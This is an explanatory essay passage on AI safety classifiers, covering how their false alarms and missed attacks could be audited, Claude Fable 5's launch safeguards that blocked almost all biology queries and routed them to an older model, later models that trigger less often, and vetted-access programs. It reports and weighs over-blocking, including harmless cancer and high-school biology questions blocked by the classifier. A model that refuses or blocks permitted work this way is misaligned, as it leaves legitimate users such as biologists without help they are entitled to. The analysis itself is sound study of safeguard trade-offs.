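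The developers chose the thresholds, ran the classifiers on their own traffic and reported the totals, none of which measure false alarms. An independent auditor could estimate precision by labelling a random sample of flagged exchanges. A sample of 400 would give an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points.

Missed attacks are harder to audit. If one unflagged exchange in 10,000 were harmful, an auditor would need to read about 30,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reading the exchanges that the probe escalated and the second stage cleared would probably take less work per missed attack found, but it would not reveal attacks that the probe missed.

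### Blocking most of biology in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic took a much stricter approach with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in June 2026. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers queries on some topics instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, lists the topics as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another).

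Anthropic reported in its announcement that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This can't be compared directly with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many requests and the two systems cover different topics. If each request had the same independent chance of triggering the safeguards, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of requests in ten-request sessions and 0.05% in hundred-request sessions.

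Anthropic explained the stricter approach in the system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It judged that the same underlying model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives.

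Users soon complained that basic questions about cancer and security had triggered the safeguards. In Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a reporter trying to reproduce this asked how misinformation about cancer spreads online and what types of cancer there are, and the service switched to Opus 4.8.

In an informal test published on the site seconds0, Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The classifier blocked every question on high-school biology and 73% of those on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The overall figure depends on the mix of subjects, and it may not hold in future because Anthropic can change the classifier at any time.

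The result is what one would expect from a classifier that blocks biology as a topic, though the site calls it a misfire because virology is presumably closer to the danger than high-school biology. Blocking a cancer question is correct under a rule that covers all biology, but a false positive under a rule that covers only harmful requests. A classifier that blocked every biology question would have no false positives on biology under the first rule, but would wrongly flag every harmless biology question under the second.

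Anthropic has used "false positive" in both ways. Its biology post applies the term to legitimate users whose questions were blocked. The system card for a later version, Fable 5.1, defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". The card reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but says the classifiers will still block some benign uses as a precaution. A lower false-positive rate by this definition therefore doesn't necessarily mean that fewer professionals have harmless work blocked.

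Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the trade-off. He argues that users should compare Fable 5 with having only Opus, because Anthropic would not have released an unrestricted model. Someone who gets the weaker model in 5% of cases is still better off than someone who always gets it. A false alarm also does less harm when the question goes to another model than when it is refused, which justifies a lower threshold.

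This argument holds for users whose requests rarely involve the blocked topics. A biologist whose questions nearly all trigger the safeguards gains very little from the new model, however low the average trigger rate is.

### Fewer triggers in later models

Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5 with less restrictive safeguards. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz reports the company's claim that its classifiers trigger 85% less often. On the FrontierBench benchmark, the share of cases that triggered them fell from 42% to 5%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered its own classifiers in none. Mowshowitz also notes that measures of resistance to attack changed little. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

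Some of the reduction may come from changed rules rather than more accurate detection. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, reports that Opus 5 allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks the same work on compiled programs. Developers usually have their own software's source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. A request to check source code may have triggered the old safeguards but be allowed under the new rules, even if the classifier ranks requests exactly as before.

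Anthropic could separate the two effects by labelling one set of requests under the new rules and running both the old and new classifiers on it. If the new classifier flagged fewer permitted requests and caught just as many prohibited ones, its ranking of requests would have improved. Neither the fall on FrontierBench nor the zero for GPT-5.6 Sol establishes this. The zero could reflect a more accurate classifier or a more permissive rule.

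According to NeuralTrust, the new cyber safeguards also use a probe to screen all traffic and a trained language model to judge the conversations the probe passes on. The Fable 5.1 safeguards remain more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable in cyber security.

### Access for vetted users

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts some blocks on Opus 5 so that vetted defenders and companies can use it for bug-bounty work, vulnerability research and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Anthropic also offered a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, a separate version of Fable 5's underlying model with safeguards lifted.

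These schemes can correct errors that better classifiers can't. In the earlier example, 1,000 people sent the same request about unpatched servers and ten of them had no permission. Blocking the request would stop 990 authorised users, or 590 if the developer had vetted 400 of them and lifted the block for those 400.

Vetting also makes it easier to justify blocking the request for everyone else, because intruders made up 1% of the original senders but would make up 1.7% of the 600 without verification. A professional who has not applied, or whose application failed, could then be worse off than before. The effect on false alarms therefore depends on how many legitimate users apply, how long approval takes and how often the developer turns them down. Verified accounts also become more valuable to steal, which is a reason to keep monitoring them.

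Both schemes are for security work. A biologist whose questions Fable 5 blocked at launch got answers from Opus 4.8 instead.

### Harms outside weapons and cyber security

Low flag rates are easier to achieve when a classifier covers a narrow range of harms. The harmless list for the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers includes writing a persuasive essay, but also many serious crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as identity theft, non-consensual deepfakes and sextortion (blackmail involving sexual images). Sharma and colleagues included these crimes to train the classifiers to flag only requests about chemical weapons.

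The model's own refusal training still applies to those requests, so the system as a whole may refuse them. But the 0.38% figure reflects classifiers that had learned to let through requests for help with sextortion. The Gemini probes cover only cyber misuse, and the successor to the 2025 classifiers targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The published results for both therefore don't measure recall on manipulation or coercion.

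Extending the same approach to manipulation would probably raise the flag rate, because requests for help with messages to partners, customers and colleagues are much more common in ordinary traffic than questions about weapons. If those requests made up 2% of harmless traffic and a classifier flagged 5% of them, it would wrongly flag an additional 0.1% of harmless requests, twice the total flag rate of Anthropic's production system.
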